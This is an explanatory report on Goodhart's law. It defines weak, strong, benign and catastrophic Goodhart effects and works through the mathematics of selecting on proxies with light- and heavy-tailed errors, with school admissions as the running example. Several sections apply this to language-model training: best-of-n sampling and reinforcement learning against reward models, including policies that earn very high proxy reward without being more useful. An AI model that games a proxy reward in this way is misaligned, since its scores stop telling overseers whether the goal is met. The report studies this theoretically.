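# Weak and strong Goodhart effects: when optimising a proxy stops helping the goal and when it harms it

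## Goodhart's law, proxies and optimisation pressure

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become less useful as a guide once people use it as a target. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so many of them adopted a target for the money supply instead. Money can be counted in several ways, and each bank chose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and hence with prices. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry by Goodhart reposted on a central banking blog, attributes some of this to the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973 and 1974. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

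At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart made a general remark: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, but social scientists took it seriously. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, writing about accountability, extended it from money to measures in general. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording that most people now quote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

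Neither Goodhart's sentence nor Strathern's covers what happens to the goal itself. If the link between money and inflation collapses, inflation may stay where it was or get worse, and either result fits both sentences. The psychologist Donald Campbell came closer in the 1970s. His law, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote as closely related in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, holds that heavy use of a social indicator corrupts the indicator and also tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant's own description allows for both outcomes, since people push on a metric until more optimisation is "ineffective or harmful".

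### Goal, proxy and error

Suppose a school wants to admit the applicants who know the most mathematics. Their knowledge is the goal, G. The school cannot observe it directly, so it sets a test and uses the score as a proxy, M. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, list the usual reasons for using a proxy. The goal may take too long to compute, be impossible to state exactly, or be unknown. Their example is "being a good scientist", which institutions replace with "impact", which they then replace with a count of citations.

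The error is the proxy minus the goal, M − G. An applicant whose knowledge deserves 60 marks but who scores 72 has an error of +12. The extra 12 marks might come from lucky guesses, long practice on this examiner's favourite questions, or a leaked exam paper.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly the school selects for high scores. Admitting the better-scoring half of the applicants is light pressure, and admitting the top hundredth is heavy. The starting level is the average of the goal before anyone optimises the proxy, which here is the average knowledge the school would get by admitting applicants at random.

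### Four shapes of the curve

As the pressure increases, the average knowledge of the admitted pupils can follow several paths from its starting level. The figures below are marks for true knowledge, not test scores.

| Shape | Everyone (starting level) | Top half | Top tenth | Top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 50 | 56 | 64 | 71 |
| Rise, then plateau | 50 | 56 | 59 | 59 |
| Rise, then partial fall | 50 | 56 | 59 | 53 |
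| Rise, then fall below the start | 50 | 55 | 48 | 41 |

The last three rows are invented. The first is calculated for a case where knowledge and error are unrelated and both follow the bell curve, with standard deviations of 10 and 8 marks. The correlation between score and knowledge is 0.78 among all applicants but only 0.36 among the top hundredth. Within that group the test has largely ceased to be a good measure, in Strathern's words, yet the school gets better pupils on average every time it raises the cutoff score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, proved a general version of this: the correlation can fall towards zero while the average value of the goal rises without limit. They call this a benign Goodhart effect.

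At a plateau, as the school turns more people away, the scores of those it admits keep rising but their knowledge stays the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out a case of this kind, in which the goal improves up to a certain threshold and then stops responding to further selection.

The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse because the goal gets worse in both. In the third, the school that admits only the top hundredth does worse than if it had stopped at the top tenth, but still better than a lottery. In the fourth, it ends up with pupils who know less than a random draw of applicants. Someone who complains that heavy optimisation "made things worse" may therefore mean either a decline from the peak or a fall below the starting point, and the remedies differ. A school in the third row has selected too heavily on a useful test. A school at the far end of the fourth would do better to drop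 the test than to keep selecting that heavily on it.

In all four rows, the average score of the admitted pupils goes up from left to right. The school therefore cannot tell from the scores which row it is in. It needs a separate way to measure what the pupils know.

### Picking and training

The school in this example optimises by taking the top scorers, without changing the applicants. Developers of language models do the same with best-of-n sampling, which OpenAI described in a 2022 post. OpenAI wants its model to give helpful and accurate answers, but people have to check answers carefully to know whether they have one. So it trains a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and uses the predictions as the proxy. The language model writes n answers, and the user gets the one with the highest predicted score. With WebGPT, a system that searched the web before answering,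 the best of 64 answers beat the output of a model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, the other main method.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The system acts and receives a reward, which here is the proxy. The training algorithm then makes the well-rewarded actions a little more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. This is like a school coaching its pupils a little after every mock exam instead of selecting among them.

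Researchers compare the pressure that the two methods apply using KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far an optimised policy has moved from the policy it started as. Keeping only the top fraction α of outcomes gives a divergence of −ln α nats, so keeping the top tenth gives 2.3 nats and the top hundredth 4.6. Picking the best of n gives ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. This grows very slowly with n (the best of 64 gives only about 3.2), so developers who want to optimise further turn to training. In the settings that OpenAI had studied by 2022, such as summarising text, reinforcement learning could typically move a policy about 10 nats before performance on the goal began to decline. Picking would need around 60,000 candidates for each answer to move it as far.

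A nat of divergence does not have the same effect under both methods, though. OpenAI found that over short distances, picking gained more than the other method for the same divergence, so a curve measured under one method does not carry over unchanged to the other.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether the curve keeps rising or turns down depends a good deal on how extreme the errors can get. The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the rare, extreme values lie, and it is usually called heavy if it thins out more slowly than the tail of an exponential distribution. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contrasts human heights with city sizes. The tallest and shortest men in the record books measured 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. The largest American city in the 2000 census, New York, had 8 million people, and the smallest town, Duffield in Virginia, had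 52, a ratio of more than 150,000. Heights have a light tail, while city sizes have a heavy one.

Bell curves and power laws differ more the further out one goes. On a bell curve, a value more than four standard deviations above the average is about 700 times rarer than one more than two above it, and a value more than eight above is about 50 billion times rarer still. Under a power law, which city sizes roughly follow, each doubling of the threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by the same number. That number is about 2.8 for an exponent of 2.5, which is in the middle of the range that Newman gives for most natural power laws.

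A very high test score requires either great knowledge or a large error. If errors are distributed like heights, nobody gains a huge number of marks by luck, so the top scorers are mostly people who know a lot. But if errors are distributed like city sizes while knowledge is distributed like heights, a few applicants have errors far larger than any difference in knowledge, and they take a growing share of the places as the school becomes stricter.

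The effect of optimising a proxy depends on how heavy the tail of its error is relative to the tail of the goal, which is hard to determine in practice. Citations, for example, are a standard proxy for scientific merit and, according to Newman, follow a power law. That alone does not make them a dangerous proxy, because the real worth of scientific papers might be just as unequal. Finding out would require examining the error separately, which takes an independent measurement of the goal.

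### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Heavy-tailed luck is only one reason that optimising a proxy can fail. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorted the mechanisms into four types in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*, using height and basketball as the running example. A longer paper on variants of Goodhart's law expanded the scheme, and the phrase "ineffective or harmful" comes from that paper. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant credited David Manheim with helping to write it.

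Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind. Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a high error in the proxy. Height helps in basketball, but the best player of the day was 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into an unfamiliar range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the 272-centimetre man in the height comparison above, grew that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

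In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy directly has no effect on the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other agents, who manipulate the proxy for their own ends because they know that someone is using it to choose. For example, young players who hope for a professional contract may lie about their height.

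Garrabrant considers the first kind the mildest but also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical. He thinks the adversarial kind is the main mechanism behind the original law. This agrees with Goodhart's recollection that people under control have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to the target, and that authorities who have announced a target are tempted to make it look as if they had met it. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the kinds often occur together. They also link the causal kind to the difference between picking and training, or more broadly between selecting and intervening. A regulator who only selects among existing cases can run into the first two kinds, but the causal kind arises only when the regulator changes something. The four kinds describe causes and do not correspond one to one with the four curves.

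### Wasted effort or damage

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect weak when further optimisation of the proxy is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful, although other researchers draw the line elsewhere. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of general-purpose AI, adopts the distinction and stresses that, in the worst version of the strong case, the expected value of the goal can fall without limit.

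Weak and strong Goodhart effects call for different degrees of caution. On a plateau, going too far wastes time and money. The school marks thousands of extra scripts for nothing, but stopping a bit early or very late makes little difference to the goal. A more powerful method of optimising doesn't make matters worse either. Where the goal declines, each further step does harm, so it is important to stop near the peak, but the person deciding when to stop usually sees only the proxy, which is still going up. A stronger optimiser is then a liability, since it gets past the peak sooner and can go much further down the other side. Manheim and Garrabrant have this in mind when they write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and that these effects matter most in artificial intelligence, which supplies more of that power.

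## What researchers mean by a weak and a strong Goodhart effect

Researchers roughly agree that a weak Goodhart effect wastes effort and a strong one does damage, but their exact definitions differ. They can therefore agree on every number along a curve and still disagree about whether it shows a weak, strong or catastrophic effect.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed a case where this happens. The candidates' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the starting level is 0.5. The proxy adds an independent error to each true value. The errors follow a power law, so most are tiny but a few are much larger. The table gives figures for an exponent of 3.5 and a smallest error of 0.01.

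| Candidates selected | Average goal | Correlation of goal and proxy within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| Top half | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Top tenth | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Top hundredth | 0.99 | −0.36 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.31 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.84 | −0.22 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.69 | −0.12 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.58 | −0.05 |
| Limit of ever stricter selection | 0.50 | 0 |

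The proxy looks very good at first, and moderate selection on it works very well. When selection is stricter than about the top 1%, the heavy tail of the error dominates, and in the limit the selected group is no better than a random draw, though it is never worse.

### Worse than what?

Besides El-Mhamdi and Hoang, Sohl-Dickstein (2022) also uses the phrase "strong version of Goodhart's law", in *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, an essay on his own website. He arrived at it from overfitting in machine learning. Suppose a researcher wants a program that labels new photographs correctly. Her goal is accuracy on a set of test images, which she may not use for training, so she trains on other images. She also trains on a different score, because accuracy does not change smoothly with the program's parameters and is hard to optimise directly. Her proxy is this score on the training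 images. At first the proxy and the goal improve together. Once training has exhausted what the two have in common, the proxy keeps improving but the goal does not, which Sohl-Dickstein identifies with the ordinary Goodhart's law. With still more training the goal often gets worse, and he calls that the strong version.

He words it in two ways. In his formal statement, once people optimise a measure effectively, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse". A few lines later he writes that the goal will end up "much worse than if you had done nothing at all". Both hold if the error on new data grows without limit, as he says it often does, because it must eventually exceed the error of the untrained program. In milder cases, only the first holds. A classifier whose accuracy slips from 95 to 90 per cent has grown worse but is still far better than an untrained one that guesses.

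His examples from society, which he calls "possibly facile", have the same ambiguity. In one, the goal is a healthy population, the proxy is access to nutrient-rich food, and the result is the obesity epidemic. Health may have declined from some earlier best, but few people would say that a population with too much food is less healthy than one that never had enough. In another, cash bonuses for publications lead to paper mills and incorrect results. It is at least plausible that science is now worse off than it would have been without bonuses, but the essay contains no measurement of this.

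Sohl-Dickstein separates his claim from overfitting in the strict sense, which means only that results on the proxy have become better than results on the goal. That gap can widen while the goal improves, as it does for the school with bell-curve errors. He makes the same point about the optimiser's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated. The curse explains why the gap between proxy and goal grows, but not why the goal would get worse in absolute terms.

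Sohl-Dickstein thinks things can get worse because a model's capacity matches the difficulty of the proxy task too closely. In a small experiment, he fitted three models to the same ten data points. The 4-parameter model could not fit every point but gave a smooth approximation. The 10,000-parameter model fitted every point and stayed smooth in between. The 10-parameter model could fit every point only by swinging wildly everywhere else, so it would do very badly on a new input. On this account, a much stronger optimiser can be safer than a middling one, which seems at odds with a law that too much efficiency makes things worse. He admits that his general statement leaves out such variation, and he warns against trying to fix institutions by making them better at pursuing the wrong goals.

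Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the goal with its peak. They work with Markov decision processes, models of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects reward along the way. They rescale the goal so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then train policies on the proxy under steadily increasing pressure. Their "normalised drop height" is the distance from the highest value that the goal reaches along the way to its value at full pressure. (The formula as printed subtracts in the other order and yields a negative number, but they discuss the drop as a positive one.)

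This measures the size of a decline and does not sort cases into weak and strong. A steady rise and a plateau both give zero. The measure doesn't compare the final level with the starting one, so a goal that climbs from 0.2 to 0.9 and slips back to 0.6 has a drop of 0.3, and so does one that sinks steadily from 0.5 to 0.2, though most people would much prefer the first. Karwowski and colleagues also tried four more elaborate measures on a large set of simulated environments. One of them also uses the value the goal would have reached under the same pressure if they had trained on the goal itself. All five measures agreed closely, so the researchers kept the simplest.

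*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper about training language models on imperfect reward models, also uses the starting level as its baseline. It calls an outcome catastrophic when the end result of optimising the proxy is no better than not optimising at all. This definition is less severe than the word suggests, because the goal can end exactly where it began. The loss is then the resources spent on optimisation plus the gains that a better stopping point would have kept. A proxy made of pure noise, under which the goal never moves, also meets the definition.

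### Correlation or value

El-Mhamdi and Hoang define the weak and strong effects by the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates. Let α be the share of candidates selected, for instance the top 1 per cent by proxy score, and let ρ(α) be the correlation within that share. As α shrinks, the effect is weak if ρ(α) is near zero and strong if it is negative. They also define an "infinite" Goodhart effect, in which the average value of the goal falls without limit. Defining the effects by correlation makes precise Strathern's remark that a measure "ceases to be a good measure", since a measure uncorrelated with the goal among the remaining candidates cannot help anyone choose between them.

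The link from correlation to the goal itself is less direct. Raising the cutoff m on the proxy M removes the candidates just above the old cutoff. The average goal of the remaining group goes up if those candidates were worse than the group as a whole, and down if they were better:

d/dm E[G | M > m] = h(m) · (E[G | M > m] − E[G | M = m])

Here E[G | M > m] is the average goal above the cutoff, and E[G | M = m] is the average goal at the cutoff. The term h(m) is the rate at which a small rise in the cutoff removes members of the group, and it is never negative. When the correlation is negative, the candidates nearest the cutoff are usually the best ones, so removing them lowers the average goal.

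When the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group turns negative, selecting harder usually lowers the average goal, but not always, because the correlation summarises the whole group and the formula concerns only its edge. In the case tabulated above, the correlation passes through zero at about the top 5 per cent, but the average goal continues to rise, from 0.97 to 0.99, until about the top 1.4 per cent. Anyone who stopped as soon as the correlation turned negative would stop somewhat early, missing a small gain but avoiding any fall in the average goal.

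It is much larger in the bell-curve case, where the average goal rises forever although the correlation shrinks very slowly towards zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak Goodhart's law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* has a similar scheme, in which a correlation that shrinks to zero from above marks the weak regime, where optimisation becomes useless. That description is wrong for bell curves, because optimisation keeps raising the average goal.

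This is why Majka and El-Mhamdi introduced the benign effect and moved the emphasis from correlation to value. They define four outcomes, all in terms of what happens as the cutoff on the proxy goes up to its limit:

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Beyond some cutoff the correlation stays positive, and the average goal tends to the highest value that the goal can take |
| Benign | The correlation tends to zero, and the average goal still tends to the highest value |
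| Weak | Beyond some cutoff the average goal stays below a fixed level that is short of the highest value |
| Strong | The average goal tends to the lowest value that the goal can take |

These definitions compare the goal with the lowest and highest values it could take, not with its starting level or the peak it reached. This makes the standard for a strong effect very demanding. The researchers give an example that meets it, in which large errors go together with small values of the goal, and the average goal falls to its minimum of zero. But a goal that can range from 0 to 1, starts at 0.5 and settles at 0.1 shows only a weak effect by this table, although optimising the proxy has removed most of the goal's starting value.

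The conditions also overlap. If the average goal tends to its minimum, then beyond some cutoff it stays below any fixed level above that minimum, so every strong case also meets the formal condition for a weak one. Separating the two requires adding "and not strong" to the definition of weak. The benign case similarly passes the formal test for no Goodhart effect, because with bell curves the correlation is positive at every cutoff and reaches zero only in the limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi's verbal descriptions avoid this second overlap, because they require the proxy to "stay informative" if there is to be no effect.

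Their usage also varies. In the text before the table, they use "strong" for any case in which the average goal decreases, and attribute that sense to El-Mhamdi and Hoang. The table's condition requires more than a decrease. Papers also differ in how they use "benign". *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses it for any case where the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation remains useful. This includes some cases where the proxy stays informative to the very end, which Majka and El-Mhamdi classify as having no Goodhart effect.

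### How far the pressure goes

Majka and El-Mhamdi's four outcomes hold only in the limit. So does one of the results that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic, in which the average goal returns to its starting level as the cutoff on the proxy rises without bound. In the table at the top, however, selecting one candidate in 10,000 still gives an average of 0.84, and selecting one in a million gives 0.58. Selecting one in a million amounts to 13.8 nats of KL divergence, more than picking the best of 60,000. A proxy can therefore be correctly called "catastrophic" and still work well at any selection pressure people are likely to apply.

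Kwa and colleagues also use the word for a different kind of result. When the errors of a reward model have a heavy enough tail, there are policies that earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward and stay extremely close to the original model in KL divergence, but are no more useful than that model. The result shows that such policies exist, not that training would find one. They think it more likely that the divergence would grow along with the reward during training, which could allow progress on the goal.

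El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider both finite pressure and the limit, and whether a case counts as weak or strong can depend on which one is used. They call the tabulated case strong because the correlation is negative over a vast range of pressures. In the limit the correlation rises back to zero, which alone would make the case weak. This problem hardly arises for Karwowski and colleagues. Their decision processes have finitely many states and actions, so some policy earns the maximum proxy reward, and full pressure means reaching that policy.

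In overfitting, the middle of a curve can matter as much as its end. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to "double descent", in which a neural network's error on new data first falls, then rises, then falls again as training goes on. If the second fall takes the error below its earlier best, the rise doesn't count as harm under a definition based on the limit. The drop height is also zero, since the best value comes last. But an engineer who stopped training in the middle would have a worse network than she had before. Engineers commonly guard against this by holding back a third set of data and stopping when performance on it begins to decline. Sohl-Dickstein considers this the most effective protection against severe overfitting. It relies on an independent measurement of something close to the goal.

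### One curve, several verdicts

These are the verdicts on the curve that rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and goes back to 0.5.

| Definition | What it measures | Point of comparison | Pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein, "done nothing at all" | Value of the goal | Starting level | Not specified | Not strong |
| Sohl-Dickstein, "grow worse" | Value of the goal | Earlier value | Not specified | Strong |
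| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Correlation among top scorers | Zero | Finite and limit | Strong |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, summary table | Average goal | Highest and lowest possible values | Limit | Weak |
| Kwa and colleagues | Average goal | Starting level | Limit | Catastrophic |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Value of the goal | Peak | Up to full pressure | A drop of 0.49 |

These verdicts don't contradict each other once the definitions are spelled out, but confusion arises when one paper repeats another's claim with only the label attached. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that a heavy-tailed error unrelated to the goal can produce a "strong" effect. Someone who reads that with Sohl-Dickstein's second wording in mind will conclude that such errors can make selection worse than choosing at random, which never happens in this example. A reader who sees the same case labelled "weak" may instead expect the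 goal to level off harmlessly, and keep selecting long after the goal has lost a third of its value.

"Weak" has another sense in the debate over whether very capable AI would cause human extinction. There it describes a less demanding version of a claim, even though the outcome in question is still extinction.

### Stall, decline from the peak, fall below the start

Three descriptions avoid most of this. A stall means the goal stops improving while the proxy continues to rise. The other two are the kinds of worsening from the school example. A decline from the peak means the goal falls from its best level, whether or not it stays above its starting level, and a fall below the start means it drops below that starting level. In the tabulated curve, the goal declines from its peak back to its starting level but not below it. If a goal worsens from the first step, its peak is its starting level,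 so the two kinds of worsening are the same.

In this report, a weak effect means that optimising the proxy further stops improving the goal, and a strong effect means that it makes the goal worse. The kind of worsening is specified where it matters. "Benign" is used in Majka and El-Mhamdi's sense, and "catastrophic" only in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

To find a stall or a decline from the peak, a researcher has to measure the goal at several levels of pressure, because a single before-and-after comparison misses any peak in between. To find a fall below the start, a researcher needs only the goal's level after the optimisation and the level it would have had without it. The second value is hard to get outside the laboratory, and it may differ from the level when the optimisation began. If hospitals were already improving when a government introduced a target, patients could be better off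 than before but worse off than they would have been without the target.

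## Theory: selecting on a score whose error is unrelated to the goal

The easiest assumption to work with is that the error is independent of the goal. Each candidate has a true value G and a score M = G + ξ, where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. Strong and weak applicants to the school, for example, have the same chance of gaining 12 marks by guessing. Optimising means keeping only the candidates whose score exceeds a cutoff m. This is regressional Goodhart on its own, because nobody manipulates the score and the relationship between score and goal doesn't change at the extremes.

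A candidate with true value g passes the cutoff m if its error exceeds m − g. Let S(x) be the probability that the error is larger than x. The candidate then passes with probability S(m − g), and selection multiplies the number of candidates at each true value by that probability. Raising the cutoff therefore helps if it reduces the chance of passing by a larger proportion for weak candidates than for strong ones, which depends on the shape of S.

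Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the starting level is 0.5. The table compares a perfect candidate (G = 1) with a worthless one (G = 0) under three kinds of error.

| Error | How many times likelier the perfect candidate is to pass a cutoff of 2, 5 and 10 | Average goal of everyone who passes a cutoff of 2, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 7, 110, 15,000 | 0.65, 0.79, 0.89 |
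| Exponential, rate 1 | 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Power law, exponent 3.5, smallest error 1 | 5.7, 1.7, 1.3 | 0.64, 0.55, 0.52 |

The difference depends on the error's hazard rate, which is the fraction of the remaining errors that drops away with each small step further out in the tail. Weak candidates need larger errors to pass the cutoff, so their errors lie further out. On a bell curve the hazard rate rises further out, so a higher cutoff removes a larger fraction of the weak candidates than of the strong ones, and the average goal value rises. In an exponential tail the rate is constant, so a higher cutoff removes the same fraction of both. In a power-law tail the rate falls further out, so a higher cutoff removes a larger fraction of the strong candidates.

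The same cutoff applies different selection pressure in each row. A cutoff of 10 admits about 4 candidates in 1,000 under the power law, 8 in 100,000 under the exponential and 1 in 10²⁰ under the bell curve. When errors are this large compared with the goal, gaining the bell curve's advantage takes an enormous number of candidates.

### Where a very high score comes from

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), the forum post in which Kwa and Thomas first presented their results, addresses the same question by asking which combinations of goal and error most often add up to a very high score. Suppose both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is 6. A candidate with 3 of each is about 8,100 times likelier than one with 6 of goal and none of error, or the reverse. This is because a bell curve falls off faster the further out it goes, so that fewer than 1 per cent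 of the values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. The top scorers therefore have fairly high values of both goal and error.

Now suppose the goal and the error both have a heavy tail, with a density that falls off like e^(−√x). For a total of 100, the combination 50 + 50 is about 63 times less likely than 100 + 0. The top scorers are therefore either brilliant or extremely lucky, with little of both, and the two kinds are equally common. This balance depends on the goal and the error being equally spread out. If the goal is half as spread out as the error, so that its 99th percentile lies half as far out, brilliant scorers become ever rarer relative to lucky ones as the cutoff rises, and in the limit almost every top scorer is just lucky.

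### Exponential error: an exact plateau

El-Mhamdi and Hoang start with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error of rate λ, whose average is 1/λ. Exponential errors are memoryless, so if an error is known to exceed x, its expected excess over x is still 1/λ, however large x is.

Once the cutoff is above 1, even a perfect candidate needs some luck to pass. A candidate with true value g then passes with probability e^(−λ(m − g)), which equals e^(−λm) · e^(λg). The cutoff appears only in the first factor, which is the same for everybody, so it cancels when one works out the make-up of the selected group. The share of candidates at each g is proportional to e^(λg) whatever the cutoff, and their average is

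E[G | M > m] = 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ, for every m of 1 or more.

With a rate of 10, so that the average error is a tenth of the goal's range, this gives 0.90. The plateau begins when the school admits a share (1 − e^(−λ))/λ of the candidates, here the top 10 per cent. The top half averages 0.74, the top quarter 0.86 and the top tenth 0.90, and the top one in a million still averages 0.90. With a rate of 1, the average error is as large as the goal's whole range. The plateau then begins at the top 63 per cent, at a level of only 0.58. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang also express these results through the correlation, but there they take the variance of the goal to be 1 when it is 1/12, so the rate is the safer guide.)

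Memorylessness also explains why the correlation on the plateau is exactly zero, which is the weak Goodhart effect in its pure form. Candidates who pass beat the cutoff by 1/λ on average, whether they are good or bad, so a higher score within the group is no evidence of a higher true value.

The average can level off even when the goal has no upper limit. If knowledge follows a bell curve with an average of 50 marks and a standard deviation of 10, and the error is exponential with an average of 8, the average knowledge of admitted pupils rises towards 50 + 10²/8 = 62.5 marks as the cutoff rises, but never passes it. With bell-curve errors of similar size, the average is 71 when only the top 1% are admitted, and it keeps rising as the cutoff does.

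### Bell curves on both sides

When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the expected goal rises linearly with the score. In the school example, where knowledge has a standard deviation of 10 marks and luck has one of 8, each extra mark on the test comes with 10²/(10² + 8²) = 0.61 marks of knowledge on average, however high the score. The other 39 per cent is luck, so selection is inefficient, but a higher score always means higher expected knowledge.

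The correlation falls because the selected scores bunch together just above the cutoff. In the top hundredth, test scores have a standard deviation of only 4 marks, while pupils with the same score still differ in knowledge by a standard deviation of 6.2 marks. Differences in score therefore explain little of the differences in knowledge within that group. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation within the top share α eventually shrinks extremely slowly, in proportion to 1/√(ln(1/α)). They consider the proxy essentially fine as long as α is larger than about e^(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. For a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99, that limit is about one candidate in 50 billion, where the correlation within the selected group is still about 0.7.

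### Power-law error: a rise and a return

Power-law errors, with the goal again spread evenly between 0 and 1, produced the curve that rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and sinks back to 0.5. While the cutoff is below the best true value, the good candidates pass with any error at all and most of the weak ones fail, so selection works almost perfectly. Once the cutoff exceeds 1 by more than the smallest error, everyone needs unusual luck, and from then on the slowly thinning tail gives good candidates less and less advantage. For high cutoffs, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's expansion gives an average goal of about

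0.5 + (β − 1)/(12m),

where β is the exponent.

The size of the error doesn't appear in this formula. Making all errors ten times smaller leaves the average goal at each high cutoff unchanged, but fewer candidates pass that cutoff, about 300 times fewer when the exponent is 3.5. With a more accurate proxy of this sort, the decline therefore still happens, but it starts at a much higher selection pressure.

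The correlation turns negative because candidates that need a larger error to pass the cutoff also exceed it by more on average. If a power-law error with exponent β is known to exceed x, its expected excess over x is x/(β − 2), which grows with x. With an exponent of 3.5 and a cutoff of 5, a worthless candidate needs an error above 5 to pass, and its expected score is then 8.3. A perfect candidate needs an error above only 4, and its expected score is 7.7. Among the candidates that pass, the worst therefore have the highest scores on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that when errors are tiny and the cutoff is just above the best true value, the correlation is about −0.4 for an exponent of 3.5 and reaches its most negative value, −0.5, for exponents near 4.

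### Heavy tails on both sides

If the goal also follows a power law, it can produce extreme values of its own, and the result depends on the goal's exponent γ and the error's exponent β. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

| Exponents | Average goal as the cutoff m rises | Correlation among those selected |
|---|---|---|
| γ smaller than β (goal has the heavier tail) | Grows in proportion to m | Tends to 1 |
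| γ larger than β by less than 1 | Grows without limit, but more slowly than m | Positive, tends to 0 |
| γ larger than β by more than 1 | Returns to the starting level | Negative, tends to 0 |

The middle row is easy to overlook. A goal with an exponent of 4 has a lighter tail than an error with an exponent of 3.5, so most of the very top scorers are merely lucky. But the few who are genuinely excellent have true values close to m itself, and a handful of enormous values is enough to pull up the average. Luck wipes out the gain only if genuine excellence at level m is rarer than luck of that size by more than a factor of m. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem on this case gives a negative correlation for every gap between 0 and 2. The constant in their formula changes sign at a gap of 1, though, so the correlation is positive below that.)

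Even in the bottom row, the strong effect can be absent until selection is heavy. In the paper's example, with exponents of 7 for the goal and 3.5 for the error and an ε of 1/256, it appears only when selection reaches about one candidate in 4 million. When the goal has a ceiling, problems begin at around one in 256 for the same ε.

### Log-normal error

Log-normal errors, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, have a tail heavier than an exponential but lighter than a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve this case, so they computed it numerically, again for a goal between 0 and 1, with a median error of 1 and a standard deviation of a quarter. The average goal rose, fell and rose again to a new high, much like double descent in neural networks. They warn that the computations may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for smaller errors, and they list a proof as an open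 problem.

There is reason to doubt the second rise. The tail of this error distribution thins at an increasing rate up to errors of about 2.4, and at a decreasing rate after that. By the reasoning behind the first table, the average goal must rise as the cutoff increases to 2.4, which is about the top 1 per cent, and fall as it increases beyond 3.4. A fall followed by a second rise would have to happen between those two cutoffs, where the average stays close to 0.85. With or without a second rise, the average goal returns to 0.5 in the limit, because log-normal errors meet the general conditions Kwa and colleagues found for such a return.

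### How selective to be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from these cases that the selected share should be no smaller than ε. Since the overall correlation ρ between goal and proxy equals 1/√(1 + ε²), this minimum share can also be written as √(ρ⁻² − 1). The smallest share the rule allows is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent at 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, and few proxies in education, medicine or management come close to that.

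The rule is a sensible precaution for a bounded goal with heavy-tailed errors, though it errs on the side of caution. In the case that peaks at 0.99, the correlation is 0.9987 and the rule limits selection to the top 5 per cent, a little short of the peak. For bell curves the rule is far too strict. At a correlation of 0.99, it allows selection of the top 14 per cent, while the calculation for bell curves allows selection of the top one in 50 billion. The overall correlation hardly depends on the rare extreme errors that determine the effect of heavy selection.

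Measuring the tail is much harder than measuring a correlation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that measuring the tail takes many samples, that the available samples are often biased, and that one would also have to check whether the error is independent of the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest combining several proxies whose errors are independent, as schools do when several examiners mark the same pupil. Plain averaging shrinks ordinary errors, but the average has a tail as heavy as the worst examiner's. If one of five examiners types 1,000 instead of 10, the average jumps by 198 marks, while the median barely moves. Statisticians have built estimators that, like the median, turn heavy-tailed measurements into results with light-tailed errors, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang recommend looking at these.

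### General conditions

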